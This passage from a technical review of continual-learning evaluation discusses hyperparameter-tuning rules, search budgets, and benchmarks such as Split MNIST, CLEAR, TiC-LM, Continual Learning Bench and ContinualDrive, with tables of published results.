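### Procedures that a continual learner could follow

The simplest way to follow the rule is to tune on the first few tasks. *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, the 2018 paper that introduced A-GEM, proposed choosing hyperparameters on a small, separate set of tasks that is not used for learning or evaluation. In the version that Mai's group wrote out, the learner may go through the tuning tasks repeatedly, once for each setting. It then makes a single pass through the remaining tasks with the best setting.

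Setting aside tasks for tuning suits benchmarks with twenty tasks better than Split MNIST, where setting aside two of the five leaves only three. Tuning on one task would leave more data for evaluation, but it can't determine λ for EWC, whose penalty is zero until the second task begins. Lee's group tested single-task tuning on replay methods, which is possible because these have other settings to choose, especially the learning rate.

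In a 2021 survey, De Lange and colleagues proposed a different procedure that chooses new settings for each task. It first trains on the new task while ignoring the old ones, to find out how well the network can learn it. It then starts from the setting that should protect old knowledge most and relaxes the protection until the network learns the new task well enough.

For example, suppose the network can reach 95% on the new task and the experimenter accepts 90%. With λ = 10,000 the network reaches 62%, so the procedure halves λ and trains again. The network reaches 81% with λ = 5,000 and 91% with λ = 2,500, so the procedure stops. It never needs old data, and it looks for the strongest protection that still lets the network learn the new task, rather than the best compromise between old and new tasks.

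Lee and colleagues object that the experimenter has to know in advance which direction of change helps the new task and how several hyperparameters interact. Cha and Cho object that the procedure adds settings of its own, such as the acceptable loss of accuracy (5 points in the example) and the factor by which λ shrinks. If the starting value of λ is 10,000 times too high, which is conceivable for EWC given the range of good values above, the procedure has to train on the task about 14 times before it reaches a good value.

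Lee's group also tested rules that search again at each task but don't require a known direction of change. One picks the setting that does best on held-out images from the current task. This should favour learning over remembering, because it never measures forgetting. Two others add old data to the validation set, one from the memory buffer and the other from saved validation images of earlier tasks. Validating on the buffer gives biased results because the network has already trained on those images, and the saved images need extra storage. Cha and Cho mention a 2023 method that chooses settings with a bandit algorithm, which gradually shifts its trials towards options that have done well. This also adds training and further settings.

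The procedures also differ in cost. With 20 tasks and 30 candidate settings, and counting one training run on one task as one unit, the costs are:

| Procedure | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| End-of-training | 30 × 20, then 20 | 620 |
| First three tasks | 30 × 3, then 17 | 107 |
| First task | 30, then 20 | 50 |
| Current task | 30 × 20, then 20 | 620 |

### Whether the rule changes the result

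Lee and colleagues compared rules for choosing hyperparameters using five replay methods, each with a buffer of 5,120 images, on class-incremental and task-incremental versions of four image datasets. They averaged three runs per result. Tuning on the first task alone gave scores that averaged 0.62 points lower than end-of-training tuning in the class-incremental tests and 0.91 points lower in the task-incremental tests. In a harder sequence of 20 tasks with two to nine classes each, the average difference was 0.39 points. No rule was consistently the best, including those that chose new settings for every task.

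Lee's group also showed that the settings matter. On TinyImageNet, plain replay scored 16.3% with a default learning rate of 0.001, 28.0% with end-of-training tuning and 28.5% with first-task tuning. For iCaRL, the scores were 5.3%, 37.1% and 36.4%. On these benchmarks, tuning on the first task alone is usually enough. Lee's group see this as a flaw in the benchmarks, whose tasks are so similar that a learner never needs to adapt its settings.

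The averages hide an exception. DER++, which extends dark experience replay, lost 5.8 points on the object dataset CORe50 and 3.9 on TinyImageNet when the group tuned it on the first task. Class-incremental results on CORe50 were:

| Method | Settings tried | End-of-training | First task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 10 | 37.4 | 38.4 |
| ER-ACE | 10 | 39.3 | 37.8 |
| ESMER | 30 | 45.1 | 47.1 |
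| DER++ | 90 | 51.9 | 46.1 |

DER++ beats ESMER by almost seven points with end-of-training tuning, but the two are about level with first-task tuning. DER++ has two coefficients that balance old knowledge against new, and the first task alone probably gives little information about how to set them. The choice of tuning rule therefore has a small effect on the average method but a large effect on a method whose key settings govern forgetting. The table leaves out iCaRL, the fifth method, because its published CORe50 figures are identical to its CIFAR-100 figures, apparently by mistake.

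Cha and Cho found a much larger problem than Lee's group did, but differences between the studies could explain this. Lee's group tuned on the first task of the same dataset, tried every setting in a small grid and studied only replay methods, most of them simple. Cha and Cho often tuned on one dataset and tested on another, tried only a tiny part of a huge search space and included more elaborate methods. Both sets of results are compatible with the view that choosing hyperparameters on limited but similar data hurts performance little, while carrying them over to unfamiliar data can hurt it a lot.

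Some researchers have since changed how they choose hyperparameters. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) describes repeated passes over the whole sequence as unrealistic and selects its settings on the first few tasks. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) tunes on the first task, citing work by Cha and Cho and by Lee's group as the reason. It adds that end-of-training tuning distorts results most for replay methods, because settings such as the replay rate can adapt to future tasks. Lee's experiments give this little support. Their five replay methods lost less than a point on average without information about future tasks, although the experiments didn't include other kinds of method for comparison.

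### The size of the search

A common idea of fairness is to give every method the same number of trials. Mai's group, for example, gave each method a similar tuning budget. But equal numbers favour methods with few hyperparameters, as a small calculation shows. Suppose that every hyperparameter has five possible values, two of which work well, and that a method does well only if all its hyperparameters have good values. With d hyperparameters, a random combination is good with probability 0.4^d, and the chance that 30 trials include at least one good combination is

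1 − (1 − 0.4^d)^30

| | Two hyperparameters | Six hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one combination is good | 16% | 0.4% |
| Chance of a good one in 30 trials | 99.5% | 12% |
| Trials needed for a 95% chance | 18 | 730 |

The method with six hyperparameters may be better with the best settings for each, but 30 trials would usually fail to show it. The calculation assumes that all six matter. If the method works with any value of four of them, its chances are the same as those of the method with two, because the chances depend only on the number of sensitive hyperparameters.

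Cha and Cho's search spaces are far larger than this. They varied seven general settings for every method, which gives 5,000 combinations. DER has one additional setting of its own, which brings its total to 25,000, and FOSTER has six, which bring its total to 50 million. They drew 30 combinations for each method.

Their tables make it possible to check how well the search worked, because they also give each method's accuracy on the tuning classes with its published settings. The next table shows the harmonic mean by which Cha and Cho selected settings, calculated from their average scores for ten ImageNet tasks:

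| Method | Own settings | Published settings | Best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0 | 48.8 | 51.2 |
| DER | 1 | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| WA | 2 | 60.1 | 61.2 |
| MEMO | 2 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| BiC | 3 | 49.0 | 60.1 |
| PODNet | 5 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| FOSTER | 6 | 65.0 | 64.5 |

The search improved BiC by 11 points and PODNet by seven, but found nothing better than the published settings for MEMO and FOSTER, the two methods that then did worse than expected on the new classes. The half-point losses are within the noise. Thirty trials may have been too few for these two methods, and Cha and Cho's tables don't include results with the published settings on the new classes, which would have been a useful check. The number of settings doesn't explain the pattern by itself, since PODNet has five and gained a lot while MEMO has two and gained nothing.

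Giving complicated methods more trials creates the opposite bias if researchers choose settings and report scores on the same data. Lee's group tried 10 settings for plain replay, 30 for ESMER and 90 for DER++. If all of a method's settings were equally good and each score had random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best score would be too high by about 1.5 points on average with 10 settings, 2 with 30 and 2.5 with 90. Training again with new seeds before reporting, as van de Ven and Tolias did, removes most of this error.

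Published searches vary widely in size. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) uses 200 trials per method and selects hyperparameters by a weighted sum of accuracy on the first task, accuracy on the latest task and average accuracy. The weighted sum is meant to keep the search from favouring a network that remembers everything but learns nothing new, or the reverse. Different weights could select different hyperparameters.

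Limiting the hyperparameter search also makes the test more realistic, because users have limited tuning budgets too. Mai's group tested CN-DPM, which trains a separate generative model and classifier for each part of the data. It was competitive on 20-task Split CIFAR-100 (14.0%, against 7.6% for experience replay with 1,000 images), but on CORe50 it scored 7.6%, no better than naive training. The group attributes this to its sensitivity to hyperparameters, which makes good results on a new dataset unlikely when the tuning budget is small. The comparison might come out differently with thousands of trials, so scores at one tuning budget can't settle which method is better. Plotting accuracy against the number of trials would show which method does better at each budget.

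Hyperparameter searches can leave out choices that affect the results. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, varied how many of a network's layers were trainable, which comparisons usually keep fixed. On MNIST, three similar sets of small greyscale images and CIFAR-100, with 11 task orders each, the ranking of methods changed with the trainable layers. Two research groups could therefore tune every listed hyperparameter carefully and still disagree about which method is best because they froze different parts of the network.

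Van de Ven and Tolias suggested that continual learning methods should at least avoid influential hyperparameters. Their versions of LwF and generative replay have no adjustable balance between old and new tasks. On the third task, the current data gets a weight of 1/3 and the replayed data 2/3, and on the fifth task the weights are 1/5 and 4/5. This rule may not give the best balance for a particular benchmark, but it needs no search and uses only information the learner has at the time.

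## Benchmarks built from time-ordered data and realistic tasks

In Split MNIST, the data change only when the experimenter moves on to the next pair of digits. Most data outside a laboratory change on their own, often gradually, and old patterns recur. To test whether results from split datasets hold under these conditions, researchers have built streams in which classes return, arranged photographs and web pages by date, and simulated systems that keep learning while people use them.

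### What papers usually test

*Continual Learning* (Verwimp, Aljundi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 77 papers from four large machine learning conferences held in 2022 and 2023. All but three papers limited how many old examples a method could store, and most of the methods stored none. More than half of the papers didn't mention how much computation their methods used. The strict memory limit is therefore largely a convention, and some applications don't need it. Verwimp's group points out that many companies retrain their models from scratch whenever new data arrives. These companies already keep their old data and mainly want to save computing time.

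Their review didn't record which benchmarks the papers used, so the evidence on that question is the judgement of specialists. Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021), in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, wrote that researchers experiment mainly on class-incremental tests. Mitchell, Alliegro and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification*, still described splitting a classification dataset into separate groups of classes as the dominant setup.

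Critics disagree about which way this setup distorts results. Cossu's group object to the rule that a class never comes back after its own task. They argue that it exaggerates forgetting and makes replay look more necessary than it is, because a household robot or a self-driving car keeps meeting the same kinds of object. Faber, Zurek and colleagues (2024) argue in *From MNIST to ImageNet and back* that tasks cut from one dataset are so alike that forgetting is easy to prevent, which makes scores too optimistic. They built a sequence of six ten-class tasks from six datasets, running from MNIST digits to TinyImageNet photographs, and a second sequence in reverse order. Ten established methods did poorly on both and forgot a lot.

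The two objections concern different properties of the benchmark, so both could be right. But Faber's point fits only the task-incremental version of Split MNIST, where nearly every method scores 99%. It doesn't fit the class-incremental version, where EWC scores about 20% and the similarity between digits is part of the difficulty. Harder data does seem to widen the gap to joint training. *Is Continual Learning Ready for Real-world Challenges?* (Kontogianni, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested existing methods on a stream of three-dimensional scenes in which the model has to label every part. Every method fell far short of joint offline training.

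Some methods can't run outside the usual setup. iCaRL, for example, stores examples for each class, which assumes that every image belongs to exactly one class. Mitchell's group offers facial expressions as a counterexample. Researchers often describe an expression by recording which of 12 muscle regions are active, and these can combine in 2^12 = 4,096 ways. With 32 regions, there would be 4.3 billion combinations, far more than any dataset could cover.

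### Classes that return and boundaries that blur

Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, wrote a program that turns any classification dataset into a stream with a chosen amount of repetition. The experimenter sets the number of stages and the number of classes per stage, and the program deals out the images so that the network meets each one in a single stage. With MNIST and five stages, the settings work out like this:

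- Two digits per stage gives Split MNIST.
- With four digits per stage, each digit appears in two stages, with about 3,000 images each time.
- With ten digits per stage, every digit appears in every stage, with about 1,200 images each time. Hemati's group class this as domain-incremental learning.

They used the program to compare five methods on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, with three seeds. Replay's lead shrank as classes returned more often, although the other methods needed a lot of repetition to catch up. On TinyImageNet, LwF eventually overtook replay with a 4,000-image buffer. A plausible reason is that LwF preserves the old network's outputs on current images, and those outputs carry more information about old classes when the images include them. The ranking of methods therefore depends partly on whether classes can return.

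EWC did best with the smallest of the four penalty strengths the group tried. An even smaller one might have worked better, so the experiment is weak evidence about EWC.

In streams of 500 stages, even a network with no protection against forgetting gradually accumulated knowledge about classes that were often absent. Cossu's group cite two earlier studies of objects seen from changing viewpoints, in which repeated exposure brought results close to joint training. The 20% score of naive training on Split MNIST therefore applies to streams without repetition, and accuracy need not collapse in the same way whenever data arrive in stages.

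Repetition also makes some classes common and others rare. A buffer filled by random sampling then contains mostly examples of common classes, which need replay least because they keep reappearing in the stream. Hemati's group instead gave rare classes a larger share of the buffer. This raised accuracy on rare classes by a large margin without lowering it on common ones.

Blurring the boundaries instead lowered accuracy in one experiment in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning*. The experiment trains a simulated fruit-fly smell system on 100 artificial odours in five stages. When no odour crossed a boundary, accuracy on the odours seen so far, averaged over the whole run, was 28.9% for the baseline and 43.2% for the full method. When the stages shared half of the odours, these fell to 19.1% and 30.1%. Accuracy probably fell despite the repetition because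 a blurred stream introduces more classes early on, so the early tests have more possible answers. The full method stayed ahead in every stream, but the experiment compares versions of a single method, so it doesn't show that different methods would keep their rankings under blurring.

Boundaries matter for scoring even when training ignores them. Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, point out that forgetting and backward transfer compare accuracy on tasks, so they depend on where the experimenter draws the lines. Suppose that a stream has four stretches, A to D, and that a network has these accuracies after each one:

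| After training on | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | – | – | – |
| B | 70 | 90 | – | – |
| C | 60 | 70 | 90 | – |
| D | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |

If each stretch counts as a task, backward transfer is the average of −40, −30 and −20, or −30 points. If A and B form one task and C and D another, the first task scores 80% just after training and 55% at the end, so backward transfer is −25 points. The network and its final average accuracy of 67.5% are the same in both cases. Korte's group cite a 2026 experiment by Filat and colleagues that found this kind of shift with the stream, model and training budget all fixed.

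In their own simulation, the way the stream was divided into tasks also affected training. A small network learned to copy a second network whose weights slowly drifted. Dividing the same drift into more tasks increased the final error on parts of the stream that were unlike its end and reduced the final error on parts that resembled its end.

### Photographs and text in date order

*The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022) avoids artificial changes by using Flickr photographs dated 2004 to 2014. It gives computers, cameras and cosplay as examples of things whose appearance changed over that decade. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) uses a version with 100 classes and ten yearly tasks of about 109,000 images each. The classes stay the same from year to year while their appearance changes, so this is a natural form of domain-incremental learning.

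According to Korte's group, the CLEAR experiments showed that a common way of testing inflates scores. Ordinary benchmarks such as Split MNIST draw training and test images from the same collection. A model in use always faces images newer than its training images, so a test on images from the same period as the training images is too easy.

Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues compared methods given equal computing time. Plain replay's lead over distillation was much larger on landmark photographs in order of upload, the more realistic stream, than on ImageNet.

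*NEVIS'22* (2022) presents a stream of 100 classification tasks from 30 years of computer vision research, ordered by date. To build it, the researchers drew papers at random from each year's conference proceedings and kept the classification tasks with public data on which those papers tested their methods. The random draw keeps them from choosing tasks that suit a favourite method. However, the stream reflects researchers' interests, and each task replaces the last one instead of developing gradually from it, so the boundaries between tasks are sharp, as in a split dataset.

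Whether updating a language model improves it can depend on how much weight each period of text gets. Verwimp's group describe an experiment by Lazaridou and colleagues with a language model trained on news from 1969 to 2017. It did worse on news from 2018 and 2019, mostly on names and new words such as "Covid-19". Further training on the new articles reduced its perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, by 10% on those two years but raised it by 5% on all earlier years. With every year weighted equally, the update made the model worse, though someone who wants help with this week's news would prefer the updated model. Final average accuracy on Split MNIST also weights every task equally.

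*TiC-LM* (2025) applies the idea to the web pages from which most language models learn. It uses 114 monthly collections, dated May 2013 to July 2024, from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They contain 2.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The benchmark has about ten times as many time steps and a hundred times as much text as earlier ones of this kind. The model trains on one month at a time and is tested on held-out web pages from each month and on tasks built from Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and software documentation.

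Models trained only on new months forgot the older months significantly, and replay was essential for maintaining performance on the older data. This agrees with the main result on Split MNIST, even though the data are very different from handwritten digits. The practical question for *TiC-LM* is whether continued training can match periodic retraining from scratch with less computation.

Experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) suggest that it sometimes can. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes their recipe as raising the learning rate again at the start of each new collection and replaying a small amount of the original text. Models with up to 10 billion weights learned the new text with almost no loss on the old. Korte's group adds that a switch from English text to German needed more replay than a switch to another general English collection,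 and that the recipe matched full retraining only when the new text arrived as a mixture. When the same text arrived one subject area at a time, the results were poor. Dividing the data by subject had the same kind of effect as dividing MNIST by digit.

### Continual Learning Bench: improvement with experience

Many current systems based on language models keep the model's weights fixed and learn by storing notes or past conversations. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems get better at a job by doing it. The six jobs are software engineering, monitoring radio signals, forecasting disease outbreaks, querying a database, playing poker and forecasting sales. Each is a sequence of problems that have something in common, which a system can discover only by working through them. Two or three experts in the relevant field checked each job for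 realism.

In the database job, the system answers 40 questions about a collection of product reviews whose table and column names are deliberately obscure. Prices are in cents for some products and in dollars for others. The system can use up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share it leaves unused. A system that remembers what the columns mean needs fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

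A capable model could earn a high reward here without learning anything. Asawa's group therefore run every system twice, once with its accumulated history and once starting afresh on each problem. The difference between the two rewards is the gain. They divide it by the room that the system had for improvement:

normalised gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without)

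This measure has the same form as the share of the gap between naive and joint training that a method closes. Its floor is the system's own score without memory, and its ceiling is the maximum possible reward.

For example, suppose the maximum score is 1. System A scores 0.2 without history and 0.5 with it, while system B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A's normalised gain is 0.3 / 0.8, or 37.5%, and B's is 0.1 / 0.5, or 20%. B is the better system to use today, but A learned more from experience. The benchmark therefore also reports a normalised reward, which uses the no-history score of one fixed model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, in place of each system's own.

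The simplest way to use history is in-context learning, in which the model receives the whole record of earlier problems and feedback as part of its input. Asawa's group compared this with several systems that manage memory:

- Notepad lets the model keep and rewrite its own notes.
- Mem0 extracts short memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step.
- ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after every problem.
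- Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that compress their history as it grows.

The scores below are percentages averaged over the six jobs and five runs per job, with 95% intervals for the gain. The cost is for one run through the benchmark.

| Model | System | Reward | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | In-context learning | 22.3 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 19.0 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | $38.6 |
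| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 3.5 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | In-context learning | 20.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 6.6 | 14.6 | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | In-context learning | −5.6 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | $15.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | −0.2 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | $13.3 |

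Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain in-context learning beats dedicated memory systems. In-context learning clearly beat ACE and Notepad with GPT-5.4, and clearly beat Notepad with Sonnet. Mem0 matched it on gain and trailed by five points on reward, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Notepad did slightly better than in-context learning, but that could also be chance. The safest reading is that none of the memory systems was convincingly better than in-context learning, and some were much worse.

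The in-context systems could keep everything because the sequences are short, with at most 90 problems in a job. They cut their history only when it outgrew the model's input limit, so they resemble a replay method with an unlimited buffer, which is also a strong competitor on split datasets. Systems that compress or select memories are designed for histories too long to keep, and Asawa's group acknowledge that real deployments may last longer than their tests. The group also didn't test systems that learn by changing the model's weights, the approach that Split MNIST was built to study.

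The averages also obscure large differences between jobs. Claude Code gained 65.1% on sales forecasting and 43.6% on the database, so the other four jobs must average about 9%. On the disease studies, even the top-ranked system, in-context learning with Sonnet, learned almost nothing. Experts had confirmed that the hidden pattern was learnable, but the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations.

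Asawa's group also split the gain into two parts. Gain on the first problem after a change in the environment measures how well a system carries over old knowledge, and gain on later problems measures how fast it adapts. In-context learning with GPT-5.4 had almost no gain on the first problem, so it improved through repeated exposure to the current conditions. Final averages on Split MNIST can hide a similar difference between remembering and adapting.

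### ContinualDrive: updating a driving planner

A company updating a self-driving system wants to know whether the new version is better than the one in service. Forgetting and backward transfer don't answer this, because they measure change from the point when the model has just learned a task. *Continual Drive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContinualDrive, a benchmark built around the version in service. It tests two planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, which receive the positions of nearby objects and choose the car's path.

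The data come from nuPlan, a collection of real driving logs. The researchers sorted them into seven groups by type of scene, containing between 11,282 and 100,000 training samples, and updated each planner on one group after another. The order isn't chronological, so the benchmark has realistic data and a realistic question but an artificial sequence. They tried four kinds of update:

- changing all the weights;
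- training only small added modules (adapters) while the rest of the network stays frozen;
- adapters with replay of 512 stored samples per earlier group;
- adapters with a method that blocks changes in directions that earlier groups used.

They ran each of these on each planner with two seeds in one order and one seed in the reverse order, for a total of 24 runs. In the main, closed-loop test, the planner drives in a simulator for 20 seconds and receives a score between 0 and 1.

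None of the 24 runs produced a planner measurably better than the one it was meant to replace. The researchers also trained each planner on all seven groups at once. They give these two comparisons with sequential training:

| Planner and type of update | Version in service | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, all weights | 0.528 | 0.258 | 0.480 |
| Diffusion Planner, adapters only | 0.823 | 0.318 | 0.822 |

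Joint training recovered most of the loss, so learning in stages caused much of it. But Li's group call their joint runs "references, not upper bounds". The starting planner, the version in service, was at least as good as the joint one in both comparisons, which couldn't happen if joint training were a true upper bound. In the main run, Diffusion Planner with replay finished at 0.828, slightly above the jointly trained version with adapters, but the difference is well within the noise.

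Backward transfer would not have revealed the problem. Averaged over PlanTF's 12 runs, the final score was 0.135 below that of the version in service, yet backward transfer was −0.007, practically zero. The planner had already become worse by the time it finished training on each group, and it stayed that way. This can't happen on Split MNIST, because the network starts with random weights and has no earlier ability to lose. As more continual learning starts from pre-trained models, a score relative to the starting model seems necessary.

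The choice of test also changed whether an update appeared to improve the planner. An open-loop test measures how far the planned path is from the human driver's path, without letting the planner drive. On this test, six of PlanTF's 12 runs improved on the version in service, but all 12 got worse in closed-loop tests, where the planner does drive. The open-loop test takes fewer resources to run and did detect severe failures, but a company that relied on it would have approved updates that made driving worse.

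Task order mattered much more than the seed. For Diffusion Planner, replay beat adapters alone by 0.51 and 0.46 with the two seeds in the forward order, but by 0.01 in the reverse order. One group, called "stationary", caused the difference. Training on it badly damaged the unprotected planner. The group came last in the forward order, so the damage remained at the end. When it came earlier, the next update mostly repaired the planner. Replay's large lead at the end of the forward runs therefore depended on which group came last. An average over all stages would have shown the damage in either order.

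The main test uses 64 driving scenarios, so it can reliably detect only differences of about 0.15 or more. On a larger set of 720 scenarios, all eight final planners from the main runs scored below the version in service, which supports the overall verdict. In separate runs with LoRA, another way to train a small number of added weights, a few planners scored above the version in service, but by amounts too small to distinguish from chance.

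### What a finite test can certify

ContinualDrive has seven updates and Continual Learning Bench has at most 90 problems, but some researchers want agents that never stop learning, especially in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) builds on a definition under which the best agents must go on learning indefinitely. No finite test can establish that an agent will do this, because an agent that learns for a million steps and then freezes behaves exactly like one that keeps learning during a test that ends at step one million.

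Meinert's group argues that existing tests also leave out much of what makes continuous operation difficult for an agent. The usual benchmark is a short list of separate tasks, often with resets that erase the consequences of earlier mistakes. Experimenters may also tune settings over the agent's whole lifetime, which is equivalent to end-of-training tuning. Good scores on separate benchmarks don't show that a single agent has all the tested abilities.

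*Position* (2026) notes that current benchmarks mostly add artificial changes to existing games and simulations, such as switching tasks or changing the rewards. It calls for simulated worlds so large that any agent with limited capacity would have to keep learning. That would prevent an agent from learning everything early and then stopping, but a test in such a world would still have to end. A finite test can show that an agent stopped learning before a certain point, or that it was still improving at that point within stated limits on memory and computation. Meinert's group therefore proposes a small persistent world for measuring individual abilities and advises against combining the results in a single score.

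### The case for small benchmarks

Critics of split datasets still see uses for them. Cossu's group expect class-incremental tests to remain useful for trying out ideas quickly. Korte's group describe split benchmarks as controlled, reproducible tests that need few resources, and say that much of what researchers reliably know about forgetting comes from them. *LTLZinc* (2025) explains that simple images separate the difficulty of changing data from the difficulty of recognition. If a network can learn all ten digits together but not in pairs, one pair after another, the sequence must be responsible.

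Split MNIST has exposed failures that would have been hard to isolate elsewhere. By blanking out some of a network's outputs, Farquhar and Gal showed that EWC still separated the digits within a pair. Li et al. could not isolate causes in this way, because changing the order of their driving groups also changed the planner's state before each update. They therefore describe their result as sensitivity to order and don't attribute it to a group's position alone. The second task in Split MNIST contains only 2s and 3s, but in five of the seven driving groups, less than 5% of the training samples had the scene type the group was named for, because the labels came from the original logs.

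Small benchmarks are more useful for ruling methods out than for identifying the best ones. A method that fails badly on class-incremental Split MNIST has a definite weakness, though perhaps one that matters little when earlier classes reappear. Success there is weaker evidence, since generative replay did well on digits but failed badly on CIFAR-100. Mitchell's group add that methods compared only in this setup may come to fit its peculiarities.

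Realistic benchmarks are also harder to repeat. One run of Continual Learning Bench costs between $8 and $63, and Asawa's group could not afford enough repeats to give intervals for Codex. The systems use commercial models hosted by their makers, so researchers can repeat the experiment only while those models remain available. Even on its own hardware, Li's group could not get identical results twice when training all the weights. An early Split MNIST experiment can be rerun in minutes on an ordinary computer, although papers don't always give enough detail to reproduce it exactly.

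Contamination is harder to fix with more money. A network that starts from random weights on Split MNIST can't have trained on the digits before. A large pre-trained model may already have trained on data from the later tasks, as happens with ImageNet classes in image benchmarks, and its makers usually don't publish the training data. Korte's group point out that any measurement of forgetting then depends on an unknown starting point. *NEVIS'22* is vulnerable because its tasks come from public datasets. So is any test on old web pages if the model has already trained on the archive.

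Continual Learning Bench deals with contamination by using invented facts as the material to be learned. No model could have learned in advance that a column called "vrf" marks verified purchases in one particular database, because the name was made up for the benchmark. This protects the test much as random pixel shuffling protects Permuted MNIST, but it loses some of the realism that the benchmark was meant to add.
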